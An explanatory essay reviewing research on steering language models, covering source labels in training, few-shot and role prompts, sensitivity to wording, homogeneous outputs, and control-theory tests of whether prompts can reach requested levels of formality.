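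That saving appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the ordinary one 46.7. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues had already seen a more extreme version of this in artificial languages, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated strings from 32 grammars and trained some models with labels that identified the grammar. They gave each model the start of a string without a label and checked whether it completed the string grammatically. With a five-token prompt, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time and the one trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, the rates were 82% without labels and 83% with full labels.

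A model that often gets the source from a label has less need to learn to infer it from the text. When the label is missing and the prompt is short, the model has little information about the source. Higuchi and colleagues also found that training with labels improved next-token prediction only if the label was also present at use. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a similar result for text from different continents, with the lowest perplexity in models that had labels both in training and at use. These results are encouraging for someone who plans to steer with labels, but they give someone who trains with labels and then leaves them out a reason to test short prompts separately.

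Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that labels for topic and format saved no data, and neither did a score for educational quality. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traced this to how coarse the labels were. The first quality score had only three levels. A score at least ten times finer saved as much data as full addresses did, and more specific topic labels saved about half as much. Combining a full address with the fine score removed the benefit by the end of training, and nobody has explained why.

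The follow-up also used probes to predict a document's quality, and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, from the models' activations. Both were easier to predict when the model had been trained with addresses. So training with labels seems to make differences between sources clearer in the latent space, even when no label is present, though the model may not use those differences when it writes.

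Source labels are now used beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text.

### Better knowledge or a better imitation

The topic and format labels that saved no training data turned out to be good for steering. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi amplified them by computing each token's score twice, with and without the label, and exaggerating the difference:

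score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled output, and higher values push further in the same direction. Suppose a fashion label raises the probability of "makeup" from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers that of "power" from 0.2 to 0.1. At γ = 1, "power" is five times as likely as "makeup". At γ = 2, the twentyfold rise and the halving each apply twice, so "makeup" becomes eight times as likely as "power".

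The researchers used the label for a fashion blog with the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1, the model gave a sensible reason and then went on to discuss Roman clothing. At γ = 2, it gave "his taste in makeup" as the reason, and at γ = 4, his jewellery. The label for a reputable site can also lead to false claims. With the address of a medical news site, the model said that insulin and the X-ray were discovered in Paris. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and the X-ray in Würzburg.

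In a test on 50 health prompts, responses averaged 8.0 out of 10 without a label and 9.1 with a label for health articles amplified more moderately, at γ = 1.5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated correctness, coherence and relevance in a single score, so a more authoritative style could account for some of the increase.

In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) come closer to testing accuracy directly. They further trained the released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on documents labelled by source, type of content and how long the information stays valid. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, putting different labels in front of the same questions.

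| Label before the question | TruthfulQA score |
| --- | --- |
| Personal page, opinion, short-lived | 34.75 |
| 4chan, opinion, short-lived | 35.07 |
| Reddit, discussion, short-lived | 35.35 |
| None | 36.61 |
| Official documentation, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

The results are in the order one would hope for. Because the model's parameters are the same in every row, the label can't have added any knowledge. It made the model more likely to choose a correct answer that it could already produce, as in the goldfish example. Part of the gain may come from the FAQ's question-and-answer format, which matches the test, rather than from reliability. The reliable and unreliable labels also differ in all three parts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source.

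Other results make the size of the effect doubtful. Gao and colleagues reported that an invented fact-checking address raised the MeCo model's TruthfulQA score from 38.5 to 40.1. Li and colleagues tested the released MeCo model with its developers' invented address and got 36.33 without it and 36.09 with it. The address also raised the score of Gao and colleagues' ordinary model, which had never trained with labels, from 35.2 to 37.1. A difference of a couple of points on this test may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or the details of the scoring more than anything learned from labels.

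On MMLU, the MeCo model scored 36.3 both with and without an invented web address in the prompt. That fits the idea that a label in the prompt helps when the model has learned both the right answer and a popular wrong one, but does little when it hasn't learned the right answer. Only labels in the training data could increase what the model knows, and the artificial biographies are still the best evidence that they do.

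### A label that later text can't change

A language model processes a web address at the top of a prompt as ordinary text, so later text can override it. Castillo and colleagues try to prevent this by giving source labels a separate input. In their model, MANCELLE-3B, one network processes the labels and a second generates the text. The second network can use what the first computes but can't change it.

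The labels also cover much more than a document's source. They draw on 844 features, each described in plain language, and mark some as present and others as absent. Each stretch of roughly 256 tokens gets its own labels, so they can change partway through a document. To make the model depend on the labels, the researchers spliced training documents together, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next.

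MANCELLE-3B responded more strongly to steering than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, without losing fluency. It was competitive with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B after training on less than 5% as many tokens. But developers have to build in the separate input from the start of training, so users of existing models can't add it.

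## Steering by wording: from GPT-3's translation prompts to expert roles

Most models have no trained source labels, so their users have to steer with ordinary wording. This became a practical skill in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a large base model that could translate or answer questions when given a suitable prompt. OpenAI tested it with solved examples in the prompt, sometimes dozens of them, a technique called few-shot prompting. Scores generally rose with the number of examples, and many people took this to mean that GPT-3 learned the task from the examples as it read them.

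### Locating a task the model has already learned

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted this. A few sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must have learned translation from its training text. They argued that the examples mostly locate the task among those the model has already learned. If so, a prompt without examples should work about as well, as long as it makes the task equally clear.

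They tried this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and the larger Curie. Their simplest prompt had "French:" followed by the French sentence, then "English:" on the next line. A second prompt introduced a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase". The BLEU scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

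| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The colon prompt without examples clearly beat OpenAI's format with ten examples on Curie, but did slightly worse on Babbage. Adding a single example to the colon prompt made both models' translations worse, because the models tended to treat the example as the start of a story and carry its content over into the translation.

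When OpenAI's format failed without examples, the model often produced no translation, but another French sentence or a row of underscores for a student to fill in. That fits the idea of task location, since the problem was recognising the task rather than knowing French. Scoring these failures separately from poor translations would have tested the idea directly, but Reynolds and McDonell didn't do this. They also couldn't rerun OpenAI's test with 64 examples, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3, apparently with the same model as Curie, so large numbers of examples may still add something.

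Their practical advice was that a prompt has to rule out unwanted continuations as well as allow the wanted one, because a base model's output distribution covers every kind of writer who might have continued the text. Given "Translate French to English" followed by a French sentence, the model may just continue the French passage. Asking GPT-3 to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. They considered it more reliable to set up a conversation between a teacher and a student, because the desired qualities come with the roles.

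### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized a similar idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden concept lies behind each training document, such as the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which usually moves from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was" doesn't look like a real biography. But the biography pattern still explains it better than the alternatives do, so "Polish" becomes likely.

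The prediction is the same kind of weighted average as in the goldfish example, with hidden explanations in place of websites. Suppose there are only two explanations for a prompt: it is a list of translations, or it is a French document with some English in it. Bayes' rule says that each piece of evidence multiplies the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | translations) / P(evidence | French document)

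Say each solved example is three times as likely in a list of translations. The table gives the resulting probability of "translations" for a vague opening, which starts at 1%, and a clear one, which starts at 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Solved examples | Vague opening | Clear opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 99% |
| 6 | 88% | over 99% |

With the vague opening, the first two examples help very little, and nearly all the improvement comes from the next four. The clear opening alone helps about as much as the first four examples, which is how a pair of colons could replace OpenAI's examples. The table also suggests that small details should matter more with the vague opening. If an unusual line break halves the odds after four examples, the vague prompt drops from 45% to 29%, and the clear one from 99% to 98%.

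Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to a real model:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a character, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. With one more term for steering vectors, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit it. The formula predicts averages over many prompts, so its predictions are less certain for any single prompt.

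Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five hidden concepts. The models learned to use examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. Examples did not help models trained on documents from a single concept, or models trained on several concepts but prompted with a new one. In this setting, prompts could only select a concept the model had already learned.

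These small models also had some of GPT-3's oddities. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, the models did better with no examples than with a few, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural jumps between examples confuse the model at first. Examples can still hurt accuracy in recent models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one legal task when the prompt contained examples. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%, close to the correct rate of about half.

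### Several tasks at once

If a model weighs explanations against each other, an ambiguous prompt should leave several active. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* by mixing examples of different tasks. One prompt contained 80 shuffled sums, with 20 answered in digits, 20 in English words, 20 in French and 20 in Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83". Llama-3 70B gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%.

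The proportions were uneven even though the examples were evenly mixed, and the bias differed between models. In the same test, Llama gave higher probabilities to answers in digits, while Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 72B gave higher probabilities to answers in English. Larger Qwen models followed the mix of examples more closely than smaller ones. A small model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch followed it most closely. Although it was trained only on prompts with one task each, it gave each answer a probability of roughly 50% when a prompt mixed two tasks evenly.

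When a prompt mixed two tasks, its activations at one layer of Llama-3 8B lay roughly on the line between the activations for each task alone. Replacing the activation with a weighted average of the two single-task activations also made both answers likely, but it raised the probability of irrelevant answers more than a mixed prompt did. Averaging is therefore only part of what the model does with a mixed prompt.

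A user doesn't see this ambiguity in a single response. Once the model has written its first token, such as the start of a French number, that token is strong evidence for French, and the other tasks usually become unlikely. The same prompt can therefore produce an answer in French on one run and in Spanish on the next.

### Colons, spaces and scoring

A user who controls a model by wording needs prompts with the same meaning to get similar results. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this by changing only the colons, spaces, capital letters and numbering style in prompts. They compared the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The largest gap in accuracy, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 percentage points.

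That often-quoted figure is the extreme case. The median gap was 7.5 points, and for GPT-3.5 it was 6.4. Both are still large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions being followed) didn't remove the problem. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so there was no list of good formats to recommend.

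Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answer options or search the output for an exact pattern, so a model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. They tried 12 wordings on a set of school science questions. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

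I expect the second measurement to be closer to the judgment of users who read the answers. Software that has to read the answers may fail on formats that a person would understand. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 outputs from four models and found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether a program could extract an answer at all.

A stable average can also hide large differences on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, some wordings produced a right answer and others a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. The first of the Prompting Science Reports (2025), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same pattern with politeness. Saying "please" helped on some questions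 and hurt on others. These differences mostly cancelled out over the whole test, but they still matter to someone asking a single question.

### Recent models

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly N words and counted the words, so scoring can't explain their results. The table gives averages for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where N was 5, 8, 10 or 12.

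| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

People who read the instructions broadly agreed that they meant the same thing. The double negative in the second row did no harm, so negation isn't the whole explanation. In a further test on nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the original. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth with the wording "Use no word count except N". GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and a model that can draft and count before it answers might do better.

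Typing errors lower accuracy more than paraphrases do. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, spacing and other word-level noise | 6.5 | 9.3 |
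| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The last row may understate the problem, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and a language model's phrasing may be tidier than a person's. But Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of GPT-5's losses may be due to chance.

It isn't clear that reasoning makes models less sensitive to noisy prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points from the worst kinds of word-level noise, and 2.4 when it reasoned step by step. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), wrong-key typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 9 points on average without its thinking mode and 14.7 points with it, though that comparison used only 100 questions per task. Still, correcting the typos in a prompt looks like a better use of time than searching for a special phrase to improve the output.

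### "You are a physicist"

The best-known way to steer a model by wording is to give it an expert role. This seems reasonable if the prompt selects a kind of writer, because text by physicists contains better physics than the average web page. The "masterful translator" prompt was an early version, and its results were already mixed. It scored 3 points higher than the colon prompt on Babbage and 0.4 points lower on Curie.

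The fourth Wharton report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on six assistant models, using graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Some prompts assigned the role of an expert in the question's subject, others an expert in a different field, and others a layperson, a young child or a toddler. A control prompt assigned no role.

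Giving the model an expert role in the question's field made no significant difference to accuracy, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Expert roles from the wrong field made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy, and low-knowledge roles often reduced it. The report measured only accuracy, and its authors note that a role may still be useful for changing the tone.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found much the same with eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another assigned the role of an instructor with a perfect score and gave a method for eliminating wrong answers. A third asked for a reply of only a letter.

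| Model | Plain question | Expert and method | Letter only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. The top two models had almost no room to improve. The two small ones had plenty, but the expert prompt raised one's accuracy slightly and lowered the other's. Ku combined the role with a method, so the experiment can't isolate the role's effect. Still, if both were useful, they would be unlikely to cancel each other out.

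The Bayesian account offers a likely reason. A prompt to GPT-3 could be the start of a translation, a story or a worksheet, and mentioning a translator made a translation more probable. A modern assistant given a multiple-choice question already assigns most of the probability to answering correctly, so an expert role adds hardly any evidence. A toddler role adds evidence for a different kind of answer. This would explain why roles lower accuracy more easily than they raise it, although neither study tested the explanation.

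The change of tone can mislead a reader, because an answer in the style of a physicist sounds more reliable than the same answer in plain words, even though the accuracy results give no reason to trust it more. The same doubt applies to the health label that improved GPT-4o's ratings. Expert roles are a poor way to get correct answers, though they are reasonable for getting a certain vocabulary or level of detail.

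### Many samples, similar answers

With open-ended requests, users often get output that varies too little, the opposite of the problem discussed so far. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer, and compared many models' responses to a sample of them. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers. For one request, which asked for a metaphor about time, they sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Nearly all of the 1,250 responses fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

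Web text contains many more metaphors than that, and base models usually give more varied answers than assistants do. Post-training is therefore a natural suspect. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who rate answers during post-training. Given two equally good answers, raters tend to prefer the more familiar one. Training then favours text that the base model already found likely, and the result is

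P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before)^γ · exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is how strongly raters favour familiar text and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If α is above zero, γ is above 1, which makes likely answers likelier still.

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four jokes about coffee that raters consider equally good, and γ is 3. Because the jokes don't differ in quality, only their original probabilities affect the result. Cubing and rescaling these gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, so the last joke becomes a tenth as likely as before.

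This may also help explain why different companies' models agree. They learn from much of the same web text, so their most likely answers are probably similar to begin with, and sharpening each distribution concentrates probability on the same answer. Some models also train on text that other models wrote, which would have the same effect. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose rewording the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical response to the reworded request is a list of different jokes, and the stated probabilities tend to be closer to those of the base model. In their tests, this increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without reducing factual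 accuracy, and more capable models benefited more. These results suggest that post-training makes less common answers hard to reach with the obvious prompt but doesn't erase them.

### How output can be both oversensitive and uniform

A language model can be sensitive to wording and still give little variety. Sensitivity is how much answers change when the prompt changes, and variety is how much answers to the same prompt differ. A model that always gives answer A to one wording and answer B to another is extremely sensitive but has no variety. So a misplaced number can ruin a word count even though 25 models all describe time as a river.

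The sharpening formula shows how the two can occur together. Suppose a model is choosing between two equally good answers, and a small change in wording moves 10 percentage points of probability from the first to the second. The table gives the probability of the first answer before and after sharpening with γ = 3.

| Choice | First wording | Second wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close, before sharpening | 55% | 45% |
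| Close, after sharpening | 65% | 35% |
| Clear favourite, before sharpening | 80% | 70% |
| Clear favourite, after sharpening | 98% | 93% |

When two answers are close, sharpening turns a shift of 10 points into one of about 29. When one answer is a clear favourite, sharpening reduces the shift to about 6 points, and the second answer stays rare under both wordings. If "time is a river" is a clear favourite and two readings of a hard question are close, rewording the prompt will often change the answer to the question but seldom change the metaphor.

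Sharpening can't be the only cause of sensitivity, since LLaMA-2 was already sensitive to formatting as a base model. This is probably because an ambiguous prompt leaves several explanations with similar weight. Errors in counting words may depend more on how well a model counts than on which answer it prefers. But for a user who wants ten different story ideas, both the calculation and Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that asking for all ten in one response works better than sending a slightly reworded prompt ten times.

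## Which outputs a prompt can reach: the test of formality

When a prompt doesn't produce the output a user wants, a better wording might, or there may be no wording that will. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has exact terms for this problem. Researchers began applying them to language models in 2023 and have since tested whether models can write stories at a requested level of formality.

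### Reachability, controllability and calibration

In these terms, a conversation begins from a starting context, the text that comes before the user starts to steer. The user's prompts are the inputs, and a measurement such as a formality score assigns each reply a value. The reachable set contains every value that some allowed series of prompts can produce from a given starting context. A model is controllable over a range of values if allowed prompts can produce every value in that range from any starting context.

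The table shows an invented model with three starting contexts and three levels of formality.

| Starting context | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| Complaint | reachable | reachable | not reachable |
| Legal question | not reachable | reachable | reachable |

Only medium formality is reachable from all three contexts, so the model isn't controllable over the full range. Because a single awkward context can rule out a level, researchers usually allow some exceptions. If each level may be unreachable from one of the three contexts, all three levels count as reachable.

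A model can be fully controllable but very badly calibrated. If it wrote formally whenever the user asked for informal text, and vice versa, a user who noticed the swap could still get any level of formality.

### Making an unlikely word the most likely one

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) gave the first formal treatment of controllability in language models, after users had led a popular chatbot into disturbing conversations and its public access was restricted. They argue mathematically that a well-trained model can reach any meaning a human sentence could express, though perhaps with small probability. Under further conditions, it can reach any such meaning almost certainly. A skilled adversary could then steer a chatbot to any of these meanings, unless its developers block some of the routes. The argument shows only that suitable prompts exist, so a user still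 has to find them.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for such prompts by computer. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target next token, and looked for up to ten tokens to put in front of the passage that would make the target the most likely continuation. They tested Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b.

| Target token | How often the search succeeded |
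| --- | --- |
| The token that came next in Wikipedia | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so nearly all the targets in the last row fit the passage badly. The search still reached almost half of them, and four or fewer added tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets it reached, a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how many added tokens it needed. A low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that an output is out of reach.

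The 46% is a minimum, since the search may have missed prompts that work. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prompt can reach, for a single attention layer. The fixed passage pushes the layer's output partly away from the target, and the prompt has to cancel that part. Each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount, so the most a prompt can cancel grows in proportion to its length. If the unwanted part has length 5 and each token can cancel at most 0.4, ten tokens can cancel at most 4 and can't reach the target. Nobody has extended the proof to a whole model. The experiments also covered only one token of output, while a user normally wants a whole reply.

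### Asking for a story that is 26% formal

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford tested whole replies in *GenCtrl* (2026). They started each conversation with an opening line from another language model, then asked for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score was off, they sent the model an automatic message with the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns.

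In one version, the first prompt also contained five short examples with their formality levels, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100%. The table shows three conversations from this version with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

| Formality requested | Scores of successive replies |
| --- | --- |
| 25.65% | 12.27%, 25.24% |
| 76.19% | 64.04%, 76.31% |
| 96.31% | 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62%, 99.64% |

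In the first two conversations, Qwen3-4B stayed close to the example nearest the requested level and needed only one correction. When the requested level was 25.65%, it wrote a complaint about being tired of the weather, following the example "Wow I'm so tired". In the third conversation, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". When told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once".

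### How many conversations the test needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so the test relies on sampling. Cheng and colleagues divide the formality scale into N = 10 bins of width 0.1 and send m random requests from the same starting context. If a request has a probability of at least p of landing in a given bin, the chance that all m miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below an error rate δ requires

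m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

When δ and p are both 0.05, this gives 104 samples per starting context, since 10 × 0.95^104 is about 0.048. In a check on Google's Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples were enough.

To estimate controllability, the researchers repeat this from k starting contexts and keep only the values that appear from all of them. Suppose they want values that at least 90% of contexts can reach, so the tolerance α is 0.1. A value that falls short of this survives all k contexts with a probability of at most 0.9^k. The number of contexts needed is

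k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much of the final set may be there by mistake and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. Setting both to 0.05 gives 57 contexts.

Multiplying the two numbers gives 5,928 conversations, which is too few for 95% confidence in the final result. Each of the 57 reachable sets has its own 5% chance of error, so the guaranteed confidence is only 0.95^58, or about 5%. Cheng and colleagues therefore use smaller error rates for the separate steps. By their formulas, 95% confidence overall takes roughly 12,400 conversations.

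The guarantee holds without any knowledge of the model's internals, but only for the kinds of prompt and starting context in the sample. The test also ignores any bin that fewer than 5% of requests hit, which is a fairly lenient threshold because a perfectly calibrated model would put about 10% of its replies in each bin. A value is "not reachable" here if requests in this format, with this feedback, rarely or never produced it. Another prompt might produce it, and Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some input can produce even the extremes of 0 and 1.

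### Reaching the range but missing the request

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) report in *Controllable AI* that, without examples, none of Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B was fully controllable after five turns. All three tended to write too formally, and Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range of formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range in one turn with examples than in five turns without them, so examples helped them more than feedback did. SmolLM3-3B covered more in five turns without examples than in one turn with them.

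The models often overshot after feedback, going from too informal to too formal or the reverse, even though the feedback included both the target and the last score. Overshooting was more visible with five examples, the condition in which Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, prompted without examples. Coverage increased up to the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, but most measures of calibration stopped improving at a much smaller size. The 14B model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality. This figure alone is not evidence of control, because a model that always wrote at 0.5 would also miss by 0.25. However, the correlation between requested and actual formality increased with size before levelling off, which suggests that the larger models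 responded to the request but not by the right amount.

Part of the difficulty is that "26% formal" has no agreed meaning. The scoring network defines the scale, so a human writer who had never seen its scores would probably do badly too. Examples show the model what the numbers mean. With them, Qwen3-4B typically missed by only 0.09, much less than the 14B model did without them.

### Even numbers and word lengths

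Other tasks have no such ambiguity. Cheng and colleagues asked for an even or odd number, a string of 1 to 10 characters, or a sentence with a given average word length. The table shows how much of the range each model controlled after five turns with five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality | not all | all | all |
| Even or odd number | not all | all | not all |
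| String of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Clear tasks weren't reliably easier. Gemma3-4B controlled the full range of formality but not the choice between even and odd, which is trivial for a person. Qwen3-4B's result on word length was the reverse of what its formality result would suggest, and it often wrote stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". One of the five examples for that task also gave the average word length of "Stop redistribution!" as ten letters, when it is nine.

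SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed from too many starting contexts to count as controllable. A good average can therefore hide conversations in which the request doesn't work. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, had the opposite problem. They produced every level of colour saturation, but the level obtained barely correlated with the level requested.

### Some prompt or the user's prompt

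The 2023 results suggest that suitable prompts often exist, while the formality test shows that plain requests often fail. Both can be true because they concern different sets of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string of tokens and used a computer to search for one that worked, whereas Cheng and colleagues allowed only requests and corrections in a fixed format. A user can write anything but has time for only a few attempts and no reliable way to tell which change in wording will help.

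Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured what people achieve in this position. They divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

(best possible − result obtained) = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

If a perfect result scores 10, the model's best scores 9 and the user's scores 5, then the model's limits account for 1 point of the loss and steering for the other 4. To isolate steering, the researchers had image models generate pictures and asked people to reproduce each one by prompting the same model, which could produce the target because it had just done so.

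Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Participants had five tries, but their last picture was closer to the target than their first only 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. More than half of the improvement also appeared when the researchers rewrote the first prompt without looking at the target, so much of the improvement came from having several tries. A smaller study with language models also found poor steerability. Letting participants choose the random noise that image models start from, which users normally can't set, made no significant difference.

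*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports evidence that steering vectors, which edit activations directly, can put a model into internal states that no prompt produces. This supports part of the conjecture about eloquent mathematicians, but such a state may still lead to text that some prompt could also produce.

### Side effects in larger models

The largest language model in the formality test has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind leading assistants. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested some larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked the models to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly" more formal or "much" harder to read, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar numbers. They measured formality, reading difficulty, length and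 variety of vocabulary, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

This let them separate poor calibration from off-target effects. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 with no change in formality, but both rise by 0.3. The calibration error is the missing 0.1 divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. The off-target effect is the unwanted 0.3 rise in formality divided by the total distance moved, √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71. That is close to Llama-3.3-70B's median of 0.718.

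Larger models were better calibrated. The median calibration error fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but off-target effects hardly changed. For example, texts often became more formal when the user asked only for them to be harder to read. Llama-3.3-70B had a larger total error when asked for text that was harder to read but less formal (0.535) than when asked to move both in the same direction (0.404). Difficult writing is often formal, so the models may have learned to move the two together, although the study didn't trace this to the training text.

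More detailed prompts improved calibration but didn't remove the side effects. Sampling several answers and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four tries, the small Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one try. The small model could therefore produce good answers, but it rarely did. Finding them took a lot of computation, because each doubling of the number of tries reduced the error by at most 0.031.

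The 2026 frontier models may do better, especially if they can draft a reply, measure it with a tool and revise it before answering. This would automate choosing the best of several tries, and it should help most when the user's goal is easy to measure. But there seems to be no published controllability test of these models, and Amo Alonso and Pavone still used the Gemma3-4B result as their example in November 2026. Since the test needs only a model's replies, outside researchers could run it on a commercial assistant, but they would have to repeat it for each new model and task.

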